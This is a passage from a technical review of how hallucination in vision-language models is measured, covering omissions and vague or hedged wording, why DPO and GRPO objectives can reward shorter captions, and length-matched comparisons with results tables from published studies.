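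Omissions are therefore measured less reliably than false claims, which matters most when comparing models before and after training. If a judge notices only half of all omissions, a real increase from one to two missing facts per image looks like an increase from 0.5 to 1, which is easier to mistake for chance. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, the judges also agreed less about the two models trained with reinforcement learning than about the starting model. For missing facts, the correlation fell from 0.372 to 0.288 and 0.270. The paper attributes this to the remaining errors being subtler. A table that shows fewer hallucinations and the same number of missing facts is thus stronger evidence that hallucinations fell than that omissions did not change.

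### Vagueness and hedging

A description can also lose information without dropping a topic. A claim is *vague* if it is true but the image clearly supports a more specific claim that implies it and has the level of detail the request calls for. "There is a dog" implies "there is an animal", so "an animal" is vague when the dog is easy to recognise. Almost any claim could be more specific, so without the condition about the request, "a dog" would be vague whenever the breed was visible.

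A claim is *hedged* if its wording is noncommittal, as in "possibly a cup" or "a cup or a bowl", even though the image clearly supports a definite claim. Doubt about something the image leaves unclear is not hedging. The table applies both definitions to four cases.

| Wording | What the image shows | Verdict | FaithScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an animal" | A clearly visible dog | Vague | Full credit |
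| "several mugs" | Seven mugs that are easy to count | Vague if the request calls for numbers | Full credit |
| "possibly a cup" | A clearly visible cup | Hedged | Full credit |
| "possibly a cup" | A blurred object that may be a cup | Justified doubt | Depends on the verifier |

The fact count doesn't detect vague wording, because "an animal lies on some furniture" contains as many claims as "a dog lies on a sofa". CHAIR doesn't score the word "animal", since COCO has a class for dogs but none for animals. Coverage does fall, because the dog counts as unmentioned.

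Whether claim-level recall detects vague wording depends on the direction of the comparison. Under DCScore's instructions, a unit in the model's caption counts as a match if it appears in the human caption or follows from it, so "an animal" matches "a dog". *BalCapRL* instead checks whether each claim in the reference caption follows from the model's caption. This penalises vagueness, because "a dog" doesn't follow from "an animal". Ye, Zeng and colleagues praise their trained model for writing "Blackberry" where the original model wrote "cell phone", but their matching rule would accept either.

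*When More Words Say Less* (2026) measures specificity directly, with an image-text matching model that tests how well a description singles out its own image. "An animal on some furniture" fits far more photographs than "a dog on a sofa". The paper found that length is not a reliable substitute for this test. It recommends pairing the test with a check for hallucinations, because a specific description can still be false.

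CAPability has an explicit rule for the case of the seven mugs. Its counting instructions treat words such as "some" and "various" as a missing number, so "several" lowers recall but doesn't affect precision. One of its examples shows seven pig's trotters on a tray. A caption that says there are six trotters is marked wrong, but a caption that describes seven chicken thighs counts as a miss because it never mentions trotters. A caption counted as a miss can therefore still contain a false claim of another kind, in this case about what the food is.

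Object scores don't measure hedging, because a program that extracts nouns finds "cup" in both "a cup" and "possibly a cup". *ClaimDiff-RL* measures hedging in two ways during training. Its judge must treat hedging as an error when the image supports a definite claim and accept it when the image is ambiguous, which matches the definition above. A separate program counts phrases from a fixed list, including "possibly", "some kind of", "either X or Y" and "hard to tell". This count takes little compute and is consistent, but the list omits the vague words "several" and "animal", and the program can't distinguish hedging about the clear cup from hedging about the blurred one.

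FaithScore's verifier must answer yes or no, so it may mark a reasonable "possibly a cup" as false for the blurred object. The 160-image test avoids this by excluding claims that the image can't settle. However, it also excludes an unhedged "a cup", so a model gets no credit for expressing doubt when doubt is appropriate.

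## Why the training objectives can favour saying less

DPO and GRPO can both favour short captions, even though neither contains a term that rewards brevity or vagueness. In their basic forms, they apply one training signal to the whole caption, and a caption that names fewer objects has fewer chances to be wrong. Whether they end up favouring short captions depends on the training pairs, the reward and the labels.

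### How DPO penalises true statements

The probability of a caption is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. The implicit reward is therefore also a sum:

$$r_\theta(y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid v,x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid v,x,y_{<t})}$$

Here y_t is the token at position t, y_{<t} is the text before it and |y| is the number of tokens. Let z be the gap between the two implicit rewards, r_θ(y_w) − r_θ(y_l). The loss for one pair is −log σ(z), and its derivative with respect to z is −σ(−z). The reference model doesn't change, so only the model in training contributes to the gradient:

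$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-z)\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid v,x,y_{w,<t})-\sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid v,x,y_{l,<t})\Big]$$

Rafailov and colleagues derived this gradient for whole responses, and Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote it out token by token in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*. Training moves the weights against the gradient, which pushes the probability of every token in the chosen caption up and that of every token in the rejected caption down. The factor βσ(−z) is the same for every token, and at the first step, with β = 0.2, it is 0.1. The resulting changes differ in size, since the probability of a word the model was almost certain to write barely changes, but nothing in the formula depends on whether a word is true.

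The kitchen photograph shows a kettle, mugs, a table, a stove, a shelf and a window, but no refrigerator. The chosen caption might be "A kettle and two mugs sit on a table." The rejected one might repeat this and add "Behind it are a stove, a shelf and a refrigerator." The terms for the shared sentence cancel exactly, because each word has the same text before it in both captions. This leaves the marker that ends the chosen caption, and the rejected caption's second sentence and end marker. Training therefore makes the model more likely to stop after the first sentence, and lowers the probability of "stove" and "shelf" along with "refrigerator".

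If the chosen caption had instead continued "Behind it are a stove, a shelf and a window", the update would mainly raise "window" and lower "refrigerator". The cancellation is exact only up to the first difference between the captions. If both mention the stove after that point, the two terms cancel only in part because the words before them differ. Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-augmented Phrase-level Alignment*, call a loss on the whole response coarse and noisy because a hallucination is often a single word or phrase, and they propose a phrase-level loss instead.

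The loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so the chosen caption can lose probability as long as the rejected one loses more. In experiments on text, *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both fell. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a single update on one pair raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one, but that updates on many related responses interfered with each other. According to the theory in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), the problem is worse when the model represents the two responses similarly. This is a concern for hallucination training, where the rejected caption is often a near copy of the chosen one.

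When training lowers the probability of captions in a preference pair, that probability has to go to other captions, and the loss doesn't determine which ones. They could be more accurate than either caption in the pair, or just shorter or vaguer.

### The pairs set the direction

DPO teaches a model brevity if the chosen captions in its dataset tend to be shorter or to name fewer objects than the rejected ones, and detail if they tend to be richer. The effect therefore depends on how the pairs are made. Inserting an error, like the fishing poles in the boat example, makes the rejected caption longer and makes it name more objects. Replacing "white shirt" with "black dress", as Sarkar and colleagues do, leaves both length and object count about the same.

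Differences in length can also arise by accident. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) had models write their own training captions and steered the models with correct or incorrect hints about the image. They warn that giving a hint for only one caption in a pair can introduce a length bias, so they also made pairs in which both captions had a hint.

Text-only DPO usually has the opposite effect and makes outputs longer. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on human judgements of conversations. The chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, a difference of about 5%, yet the trained model's answers were about twice as long as those in the dataset. The model's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from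 the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in reward on answers the trained model had written. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so it had no very long ones to correct this. If chosen captions are slightly shorter than rejected ones, training could likewise shorten captions by more than the pairs suggest, although this experiment doesn't establish that, since its answers grew longer.

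*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) and Lu and colleagues trace part of the growth in response length to the loss. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so small changes add up over a long response. With β = 0.2, lowering the log-probability of every token by 0.01 lowers the reward of a 100-token caption by 0.2 and that of a 200-token caption by 0.4. If the rejected caption is the longer one, training can easily reduce the loss by making long continuations slightly less probable in general.

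Lu and colleagues tested the effect of the direction of the length difference by splitting a public preference dataset. They trained the same model once on 27,000 pairs in which the chosen response was longer and once on 27,000 pairs in which it was shorter. The average score on five general benchmarks was 49.7 before training, 51.0 after the first run and 40.6 after the second. The two sets could also differ in quality, but when they based the loss on equal numbers of tokens from each response, the score for the second set recovered to 49.7, so length probably caused most of the drop.

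DPO doesn't always lengthen answers, even in text-only training. With the full dataset, it lengthened the answers of Tulu 2 13B from 262 to 372 tokens but left those of Llama 3 8B almost unchanged, at 421 and 422. Averaging over tokens instead of summing doesn't guarantee detail either. SimPO, a variant that averages, produced answers of about 15 tokens in one of Lu and colleagues' experiments, where ordinary DPO produced 250. In one case it answered "Sure!" where the preferred response offered to send some links. GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to those of the starting model 79% of the time, so the win rate didn't reveal the lost information.

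A correction for long answers can also make captions less detailed. Park and colleagues add α(|y_w| − |y_l|) to the gap inside σ, where α is a positive constant. This term reduces the update when the chosen response is longer. When the chosen response is shorter, it enlarges the update and pushes the model harder towards brevity. To protect detail in such pairs, α would have to be negative.

The content of the pairs can have the same effect as their length. CHAIR-DPO, the method in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, has the model write two responses and prefers the one with the lower CHAIR_i. A caption with two correct objects and no errors beats one with nine correct objects and one false one. The ranking sometimes favours detail, since one false object among ten beats one among five. But two error-free captions tie however many objects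 they name, and CHAIR-DPO discards ties. It removes nearly 90% of the data, most of it because of ties. The model is therefore never trained to prefer the fuller of two error-free captions.

Khayatan and colleagues demonstrated the importance of content with LLaVA-1.5-7B, the 2023 model. They trained it on either of two sets of 9,000 pairs. In the first set, the two responses mentioned the same objects but differed in details. In the second, one response mentioned an object that the other did not, and the chosen answer was more often that something was absent. They then asked yes/no questions about objects:

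| Training pairs | Present objects confirmed | Likely but absent objects denied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 58.5% |
| Same objects, different details | 88.4% | 74.8% |
| Different objects | 74.7% | 89.0% |

After training on the second set, the model more often denied that absent objects were in the image, but it also more often denied objects that were there. Part of the apparent gain in accuracy came from answering "no" more often.

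### A reward that counts only false objects

On-policy training has no chosen captions, so the reward determines which captions training favours. Suppose the reward is minus CHAIR and the model writes four captions of one image with 12 labelled objects. The table shows the advantages before GRPO divides them by the standard deviation. The last column uses the harmonic mean of precision and coverage as the reward instead.

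| Right | Wrong | CHAIR | Advantage, minus CHAIR | Advantage, harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0% | +0.115 | −0.331 |
| 8 | 1 | 11.1% | +0.004 | +0.145 |
| 9 | 1 | 10.0% | +0.015 | +0.202 |
| 6 | 2 | 25.0% | −0.135 | −0.016 |

When the reward is minus CHAIR, training reinforces the caption with two objects most. The caption with nine correct objects gets about an eighth as much credit because it contains one error. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.089, rescales the advantages to +1.30, +0.05, +0.17 and −1.51 without changing their order or proportions.

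All the tokens of a caption share one advantage, so the false object in the third caption becomes slightly more likely, and each of the six true objects in the last caption gets the same penalty as each of its two false ones. If every mention has equal weight, the advantages add up to −0.41 for the 25 true mentions and −0.25 for the four false ones. An object that all four captions mention is roughly unaffected, because the captions' advantages sum to zero, so the losses fall on details that only some captions include. Long and colleagues identify this shared credit as one cause of "saying less", and their method, SCAPO, instead gives each part of a sentence its own reward.

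The incentive also depends on how likely the next object is to be false. Suppose a caption names N objects, W of them falsely, and the model could add another that has probability e of being false. The expected CHAIR would then be (W + e)/(N + 1), which is lower than the current W/N only if e < W/N. Adding the object therefore improves the expected reward only if its chance of being false is below the caption's current CHAIR. For a caption with no errors, that threshold is zero, so adding an object with any chance of being false lowers the expected reward.

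A short caption has the better expected reward here only if it keeps to the easiest objects, as Xing and colleagues' captions with the tighter token limit did. A harsher reward, which penalises any caption with at least one false object, favours fewer mentions even when all of them are equally likely to be false.

With the harmonic mean as the reward, the two-object caption drops from first place to last and receives the largest penalty, while the other three keep their order. But this reward can encourage guessing. The caption with nine correct objects scores 0.818, so by the threshold described earlier, adding an object is worthwhile if it has more than a 41% chance of being right. Shared credit also gives the false object in that caption a clearly positive advantage, so this reward could increase both coverage and hallucination.

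### What sparse labels add

Long and colleagues' other explanation for "saying less" is that many true objects are missing from the labels. They sampled eight captions for each of their training images and counted the objects that could be checked against the labels. COCO's 80 classes covered an average of 2.73 objects per caption, of which 2.32 were true. DOPA's 160 classes covered 5.13, of which 4.37 were true. Training with COCO labels therefore leaves out about two true objects per caption that DOPA's labels cover.

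Suppose a model writes "A kettle and a sink stand under a window" about the kitchen photograph. The kettle and window are there, but COCO has no class for either, so the sentence affects the reward only through the sink, which has a class and is not there. Leaving the sentence out therefore raises the reward, even though the reader loses two true details. A model that describes the background writes many such sentences.

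Labels can also mark a true statement as an error. CHAIR-DPO takes its list of visible objects from a detector and counts any other object in its vocabulary as a hallucination. If the detector misses a small cup behind the kettle, a caption that mentions the cup looks worse than one that doesn't.

Denser labels alone don't remove the incentive to say less. If the reward is negative CHAIR, an error-free caption scores zero whether it names two labelled objects or twelve. Naming more objects that are present improves the score only when the caption also contains an error, because it lowers the share of named objects that are hallucinated. So the reward also needs a term that favours naming objects that are present.

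### What limits the effect

The penalty for moving away from the reference model limits how far training can favour shorter captions, but a weak penalty offers little protection. In the solution from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, training multiplies each caption's original probability by exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. The two-object caption's reward is 0.1 higher than that of the caption with nine correct objects, so at the optimum its probability relative to the fuller caption would rise by a factor of exp(0.1/β). That factor is about 1.6 with β = 0.2, but about 22,000 with β = 0.01, the value Long and colleagues used for on-policy training. These figures don't predict the results of actual training, because GRPO rescales the rewards and training stops well before the optimum.

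The penalty also does not measure lost information. If the original model ends its caption after the first sentence 10% of the time, a model that always stops there has a KL divergence from the original of only ln 10, about 2.3, however much text it leaves out. Park and colleagues found only a weak relation between KL divergence and answer length in text-only training.

In CHAIR-DPO's results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a larger β, which penalises the model more for moving away from its original behaviour, reduced the loss of detail but didn't prevent it. Coverage on AMBER fell from 51.7% before training to 48.7% with β = 0.5 and 46.6% with β = 0.2, while CHAIR fell from 7.6% to 3.8% and 3.0% respectively. In Park and colleagues' experiments, a smaller β made answers longer. A smaller β lets the model move further, but the preference pairs determine whether it moves towards saying more or less.

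Better recognition also weakens the incentive to say less. Under minus CHAIR, leaving objects out raises the reward only when they are more likely to be wrong than the ones that remain. A model that recognises the shelf as reliably as the table gains nothing by leaving out the shelf. A model can also raise its reward without shortening its caption by correcting "refrigerator" to "stove", and the objective allows this as readily as it allows omission.

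Identifying objects correctly may be harder to learn than stopping early, however, because telling a shelf from a refrigerator requires better use of the image, while stopping early only requires a change at one point in the text. Long and colleagues and Khayatan and colleagues left the vision encoder unchanged and trained the language side of the model. Such training can't add detail to what the encoder extracts, but it can help the decoder use evidence the encoder already provides, and Fang and colleagues' results suggest that such evidence is common. Some methods, such as the one in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025), encourage this with a loss that contrasts the original image with a damaged one.

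### Predictions

Experiments can distinguish shorter or more selective captions from better recognition:

| Test | If the model mainly says less | If the model mainly becomes more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Match chosen and rejected captions for length and number of objects | Most of the fall in hallucination disappears | Most of it remains |
| Compare the models before and after training at equal coverage | Hallucination rates are similar | The trained model's rate is lower |
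| Keep the images and labels but give each part of the caption its own reward | Coverage recovers | Coverage changes little |
| Replace sparse labels with dense ones and reward true objects | The model names more true background objects | The model already names them |
| Reward short captions and nothing else | Most of the fall in hallucination reappears | Little of it does |

The last test has a precedent in text-only training. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), earlier research found that a reward based only on length, favouring longer answers, reproduced most of the gain from reinforcement learning with human feedback. The paper reports no known clean equivalent for vision-language models as of June 2026. An equivalent for hallucination would reward brevity without checking the image, so any fall in the hallucination rate would show how much a model can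 improve on that measure without learning anything about which objects are present.

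## Caption length and hallucination

Comparing captions of the same length from the original and trained models can show whether hallucination fell only because captions became shorter, but few studies have managed to do this. Captions of equal length can also differ in how much information they contain.

### Longer answers contain more errors

*Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested mPLUG-Owl, an early open model, by having it describe COCO photographs under different length limits. The share of descriptions with a hallucination rose from 33.1% at a limit of 128 tokens to 37.0% at 1,024. The trend is more credible than the percentages, because the judge was a language model that never saw the images and agreed with human labels only 61% of the time. *Hal-Eval* (2024) found the same trend for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP,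 and noted that comparisons between models can change with the length of their outputs.

In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) measured how well an answer's length alone predicts errors about chest X-rays. They asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, three kinds of question about 856 images. Answers with an error, which here includes missing a finding, averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for answers without one. Length predicted errors with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.782, meaning that a randomly chosen answer with an error is longer than a randomly chosen answer without one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

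Much of the relationship between length and hallucination comes from pooling different questions and models. Yes/no questions got answers of about 300 characters, while requests for a differential diagnosis (a list of possible causes) got answers of about 1,900 characters, with far more errors. The AUC was only 0.645 for open-ended reports, the closest equivalent to captions, and 0.449 for yes/no answers. It was 0.789 for the diagnosis question, but about two thirds of the error-free answers to that question came from BiomedCLIP, which picks findings from a fixed list and always answers briefly.

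Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that length causes errors. Crowded images could lead to both longer captions and more errors, and describing an invented object adds words. Wang and Li grouped the X-rays by number of findings, and the AUC stayed between 0.765 and 0.798 in every group. This suggests the number of findings explains little of the relationship, although each group still mixed the three kinds of question.

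### Why errors come late

The share of mentions that are false also rises in longer captions, as it did when Xing and colleagues relaxed the token limit. A long caption has more chances of an error because it has more mentions, but that can't explain the higher share. One possible reason is that models name the most recognisable objects first, so the later text is less accurate only because it covers harder objects.

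Another explanation is that the model's attention to the image fades. Xing and colleagues traced part of this to rotary position encoding, a common way of encoding each token's position in the sequence. It tends to weaken the connection between distant tokens. They pasted the same object at different places in a picture and asked the model whether it was there. The model answered correctly more often when the object was near the bottom. It processes the picture row by row from the top, so the bottom row is closest to the question. A second model, which they trained with the reverse order, did better when the object was near the top.

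They then trained a model with a new ordering that brings the image tokens closer to the text. The share of false mentions fell from 12.9% to 11.5% with a limit of 512 tokens, and from 6.2% to 5.4% with a limit of 64. Length and coverage barely changed, so shorter or less complete captions don't explain the drop. The relative reduction was 11% for the long captions and 13% for the short ones. If growing distance from the image were the main cause of late errors, the new ordering should have produced a larger relative reduction for long captions.

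The text the model has already written may also reduce its reliance on the image. *First Logit Boosting* (2026) assumes that language priors become stronger as a description grows. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* summarises earlier research which found that models rely more on their own text and less on the image as captions get longer.

### Separating length from context

Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, tried to separate the effect of length from this influence of the text. They worked mainly with three models from 2023, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, and recorded each false object's position as a fraction of the caption's length. As expected, false objects were more common towards the end.

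They then changed the context in two ways. In one test, they cropped 50 photographs to a central square with about a third of the original area. In another, they put two sentences describing the image into the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made false objects appear earlier in the response. In a follow-up, they kept every prompt at four sentences, so that prompt length couldn't explain the shift, and included zero, one or two sentences describing the image. Errors appeared earlier as the number of descriptive sentences increased.

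Zheng and colleagues conclude that length itself does not cause hallucination. In their account, once the model has described everything it recognises, it adds plausible objects to complete the description without repeating itself. When the researchers gave five different prompts for each image, about 70% of the false objects appeared in more than one response.

The experiments are evidence against the idea that errors simply accumulate with every word, but they don't separate the influence of the preceding text from the simpler explanation that models name easy objects first. Both explanations predict earlier errors when the prompt already describes the obvious objects, because only the harder ones are left. The experiments also measure an error's position relative to the caption's length, so a false object can move from 80% to 50% of the way through a caption without the model making more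 errors per object.

Their other results are relevant to the fading of attention. The share of attention on the image predicted poorly whether an object was false, with AUCs between 0.45 and 0.64 across the three models, while position in the caption reached about 0.71. The pattern of attention was a better predictor. The researchers added "There is also" to a finished caption to make the model name one more object, which was likely to be false, then checked whether earlier objects had a similar attention pattern. This gave an AUC of 0.82 for LLaVA-1.5. False objects therefore seem to be associated more with attention to the wrong parts of the image than with too little attention to the image overall.

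Zheng and colleagues used these signals to make suspected objects less probable during generation, without any training. LLaVA-1.5's share of false mentions fell from 14.6% to 11.9%, while average length went from 100.8 to 100.0 and coverage from 80.3% to 80.1%. A method can therefore remove some of the errors in long captions while barely shortening them. This result doesn't establish whether preference training does the same.

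### Token limits and truncation

A token limit is the simplest way to control caption length. It normally stops generation without changing the text before the cutoff. Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next token, the first 64 tokens are the same whether the limit is 64 or 512, so setting a limit is the same test as cutting finished captions to that length.

Xing and colleagues included a preference-trained model in their comparison, LLaVA-RLHF, which Sun and colleagues had trained with human feedback.

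| Token limit | Model | False mentions | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | LLaVA baseline | 12.9% | 80.3% | 97.2 |
| 512 | LLaVA-RLHF | 10.5% | 78.0% | 117.9 |
| 64 | LLaVA baseline | 6.2% | 66.3% | 54.9 |
| 64 | LLaVA-RLHF | 5.4% | 64.9% | 54.0 |

LLaVA-RLHF's full captions were 21% longer than the baseline's, so brevity can't explain its lower hallucination rate. Yet they covered fewer of the objects present, so the extra words didn't add objects from COCO's list. The harmonic mean of precision and coverage, calculated from these figures, was slightly lower than the baseline's at both limits (83.4 against 83.6, and 77.0 against 77.7). These results fit a model that has become more selective, but they don't isolate the effect of preference training because the models differ in other ways. In the paper's yes/no tests, for instance, LLaVA-RLHF's language model had 13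 billion parameters and the baseline's had 7 billion.

*Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026) cut captions to their first 64 tokens to test a method that steers the model during generation, without preference training. On all four models, the steered captions still had a lower caption-level hallucination rate, and their combined precision and coverage score was no worse. The method therefore did more than remove an error-prone ending. But truncation discards the later text, where errors are most common, so it can't show how accurate a full description is. It also can't lengthen a caption that stops early.

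### The attention-head study

Early stopping occurred when Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, combined preference training with a change to generation. An attention head is a small component that determines how strongly earlier tokens, including those of the image, influence the next one. LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model has 1,024 of them. The researchers looked for heads whose attention to the image dropped around false objects, then switched off candidates one at a time to see how the probability of the false words changed. They selected the 32 heads with the largest effect.

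They trained only these heads, using a DPO-style loss that favored human captions from COCO over the model's own captions with hallucinations. COCO captions are much shorter than LLaVA's, so training on these pairs also encouraged brevity, as the researchers acknowledge. During generation, they also lowered the probability of object words whenever the 32 heads gave little attention to the image.

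On 400 new photographs, the share of captions with a false object fell from 37.0% to 23.0%, and the share of object mentions that were false fell from 15.6% to 9.6%. The average caption shrank from 61.1 to 29.6 words, and object recall (coverage) fell from 0.78 to 0.70. Preference training accounted for nearly all of the shortening, since captions averaged 27.6 words with the training alone and 62.1 with the penalty alone. The penalty alone did not significantly reduce the share of false mentions.

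The captions became half as long, but their recall fell by only a tenth. Much of the lost text therefore didn't name any new COCO object, though it may have described colours or positions, or named objects outside COCO's 80 classes. The harmonic mean of precision and recall, calculated from the published figures, fell from 81.1 to 78.9. In one example, the original model's caption for a kitchen correctly named the refrigerator but invented an oven. The new caption kept the refrigerator and sink and dropped the oven, but it was shorter and less fluent.

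To test whether brevity explained the result, Sandhu and colleagues gave both versions the same token limits:

| Token limit | Version | Captions with a false object | False mentions | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Original | 28.0% | 10.7% | 49.5 |
| 64 | Training and penalty | 21.5% | 9.1% | 27.9 |
| 80 | Original | 36.5% | 13.8% | 60.8 |
| 80 | Training and penalty | 23.0% | 9.6% | 29.6 |
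| 128 | Original | 51.3% | 17.9% | 84.2 |
| 128 | Training and penalty | 21.5% | 9.2% | 43.7 |

The token limits capped caption length but did not equalise it. They cut off the original model, while the trained model usually stopped before reaching them. At a limit of 64 tokens, the original still wrote 77% more words. Higher limits gave the original more room for errors late in the caption, so the growing gap in errors between the two models is partly due to a growing difference in length.

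Most of the improvement per mention disappears when the captions are roughly equal in length. The closest match in the table is between the original at 64 tokens (49.5 words) and the trained version at 128 tokens (43.7 words). Between these, the share of false mentions falls from 10.7% to 9.2%, a relative reduction of 14%, compared with 38.5% in the main result. The 9.2% also lies within the original's 95% confidence interval of 8.6% to 12.7%. The caption-level rate still falls by 23%, from 28.0% to 21.5%, though the trained captions are slightly shorter.

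Something other than the token limit probably changed between the runs, which makes the comparison across limits less reliable. Under greedy decoding, a model's caption with a 128-token limit contains everything in its caption with an 80-token limit, so raising the limit can't lower the share of captions with a false object. In the table, that share falls from 23.0% to 21.5%, and from 26.5% to 22.3% for the preference training alone.

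A separate control supports the choice of heads. On 200 images, the same training on randomly chosen heads left the caption-level hallucination rate at 40.0%, while training the selected heads reduced it to 10.0%. But the selected heads might affect when the model ends its caption as well as how it uses the image. Sandhu and colleagues accept that this control doesn't establish better use of the image, and they call a fully length-matched test with human ratings the most important missing control.

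### Word counts beside hallucination rates

Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, report caption length next to both CHAIR scores. Their method, EGDR, involves no preference training. It adds a fixed correction to the model's internal state when that state seems weakly tied to the image, and it intervenes more readily when the model was uncertain about the previous token. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with a limit of 512 tokens, including VTI, an earlier steering method:

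| Method | Captions with a false object | False mentions | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 53.0% | 15.3% | 96.1 |
| VTI | 36.0% | 15.6% | 78.3 |
| EGDR | 29.0% | 13.6% | 87.6 |

VTI reduced the caption-level hallucination rate by about a third, but mostly by shortening captions, and its mentions were no more reliable than before. EGDR lowered both the caption-level and mention-level rates while shortening captions by only 9%, so it is a better candidate for a real improvement.

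Captions can lose content without getting much shorter. EGDR cut the caption-level hallucination rate by 45% but the share of false mentions by only 11%. If errors were independent, its captions would have to name about half as many objects, despite being almost as long. Errors that cluster in fewer captions could explain some of the difference. In the paper's example, a street scene, the EGDR caption drops an invented frisbee but also a bus that CHAIR had not marked as false, and it uses some of its length to describe cars "in the foreground, middle, and background". Alvi and colleagues don't report coverage, so we can't tell from their averages how common such losses are.

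Preference training doesn't always shorten captions much. In *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (2026), ordinary DPO reduced the average output of LLaVA-1.6 from 131 to 127 tokens on AMBER and from 164 to 160 on Object HalBench. Reductions this small can't explain a large fall in hallucination, but vaguer wording or fewer named objects still could.

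Some researchers control for caption length by dividing by it instead of comparing captions of equal length. *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) counts false object mentions per 100 tokens, and concludes from a lower rate that shorter captions don't explain its improvement. That doesn't follow when errors are concentrated near the end of captions. Suppose 100-token captions average 0.2 false mentions in the first half and 0.8 in the second. Cutting every caption in half lowers the rate from 1.0 to 0.4 per 100 tokens, even though the model hasn't changed. Adding text that names no objects also lowers the rate.

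Regression, a more flexible approach, estimates how errors vary with caption length and tests whether the trained model makes fewer errors than its length predicts. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* uses it to study training data selection rather than preference training. Unlike truncation, regression can use complete captions, but it only works well where the two models' caption lengths overlap. If one model averages 84 words and the other 44, the captions of similar length are the first model's shortest and the second's longest, which probably describe different kinds of images. Comparing captions of the same image would reduce this problem, but regression on word count still can't detect whether the trained model says less in the same number of words.

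### Preference training at matched length

*Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about preference training. For each image, the model writes three captions and then answers a yes/no question about every object it mentioned. An inconsistency is an object, such as a knife, that the model mentions in a caption but then says is not there. DPO then trains the model to prefer captions with fewer inconsistencies. The ranking doesn't divide the number of inconsistencies by the number of objects mentioned, so it can favour captions that name fewer objects.

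The researchers plotted hallucination on AMBER against relative length, using the same scale for the base and trained versions of each model. The trained version of LLaVA-NeXT-7B had a lower hallucination rate at 80% of the maximum length than the base version had at 40%, which shorter output can't explain. But the trained model's coverage was also lower (59.7% compared with 63.1%), so it may have used the same number of words to name fewer objects.

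Han and colleagues also changed the training pairs, which tests the incentive more directly. In this version, the chosen caption had to contain at least as many claims as the rejected one. The results are for LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER:

| Training | Captions with a false object | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| Fewer inconsistencies | 10.3% | 50.2% |
| Fewer inconsistencies and at least as many claims | 25.9% | 57.8% |

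About 40% of the reduction in hallucination remained under the extra requirement, while coverage rose well above the original level. Saying less can't explain this remaining reduction, because the model named more of what was in the images and still had fewer captions with a false object. The other 60% disappeared, but saying less may not account for all of it. The fuller captions had more chances for error, and the requirement removed 53% of the training pairs, which may have weakened the training. The requirement also pushed the model towards more detail instead of keeping the number of claims equal.

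## Object coverage before and after preference training

Many papers on preference training report AMBER's coverage score alongside CHAIR, the share of named objects that are not in the image. Reporting both helps show whether a drop in hallucinations came with a loss of detail. Most of these results are for LLaVA-1.5 (2023) and LLaVA-OneVision (2024), so they are better evidence about how such training works than about how current models behave.

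### Published results on AMBER

Qiu and colleagues trained three models with ordinary DPO and with DA-DPO, their variant that gives less weight to easy pairs. They also list results for three other methods, two of which appear in the table below. *mDPO* (2024) adds pairs with the same response but different images, one of them damaged. *CLIP-DPO* (Ouali, Bulat and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to choose between captions.

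The table combines these results with tests of three other preference-training methods, CHAIR-DPO, RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO. Each untrained row is the baseline for the rows beneath it. The harmonic mean of precision and coverage comes from the published averages.

| Base model | Training | CHAIR | Responses with a false object | Coverage | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 7.8% | 36.4% | 51.0% | 65.7 |
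| | DPO | 5.5% | 35.7% | 58.4% | 72.2 |
| | DA-DPO | 4.3% | 28.0% | 57.4% | 71.8 |
| | mDPO | 4.4% | 24.5% | 52.4% | 67.7 |
| | CLIP-DPO | 3.7% | 16.6% | 47.8% | 63.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 7.1% | 33.9% | 52.4% | 67.0 |
| | DPO | 6.6% | 45.7% | 61.9% | 74.5 |
| | DA-DPO | 5.1% | 32.2% | 59.0% | 72.8 |
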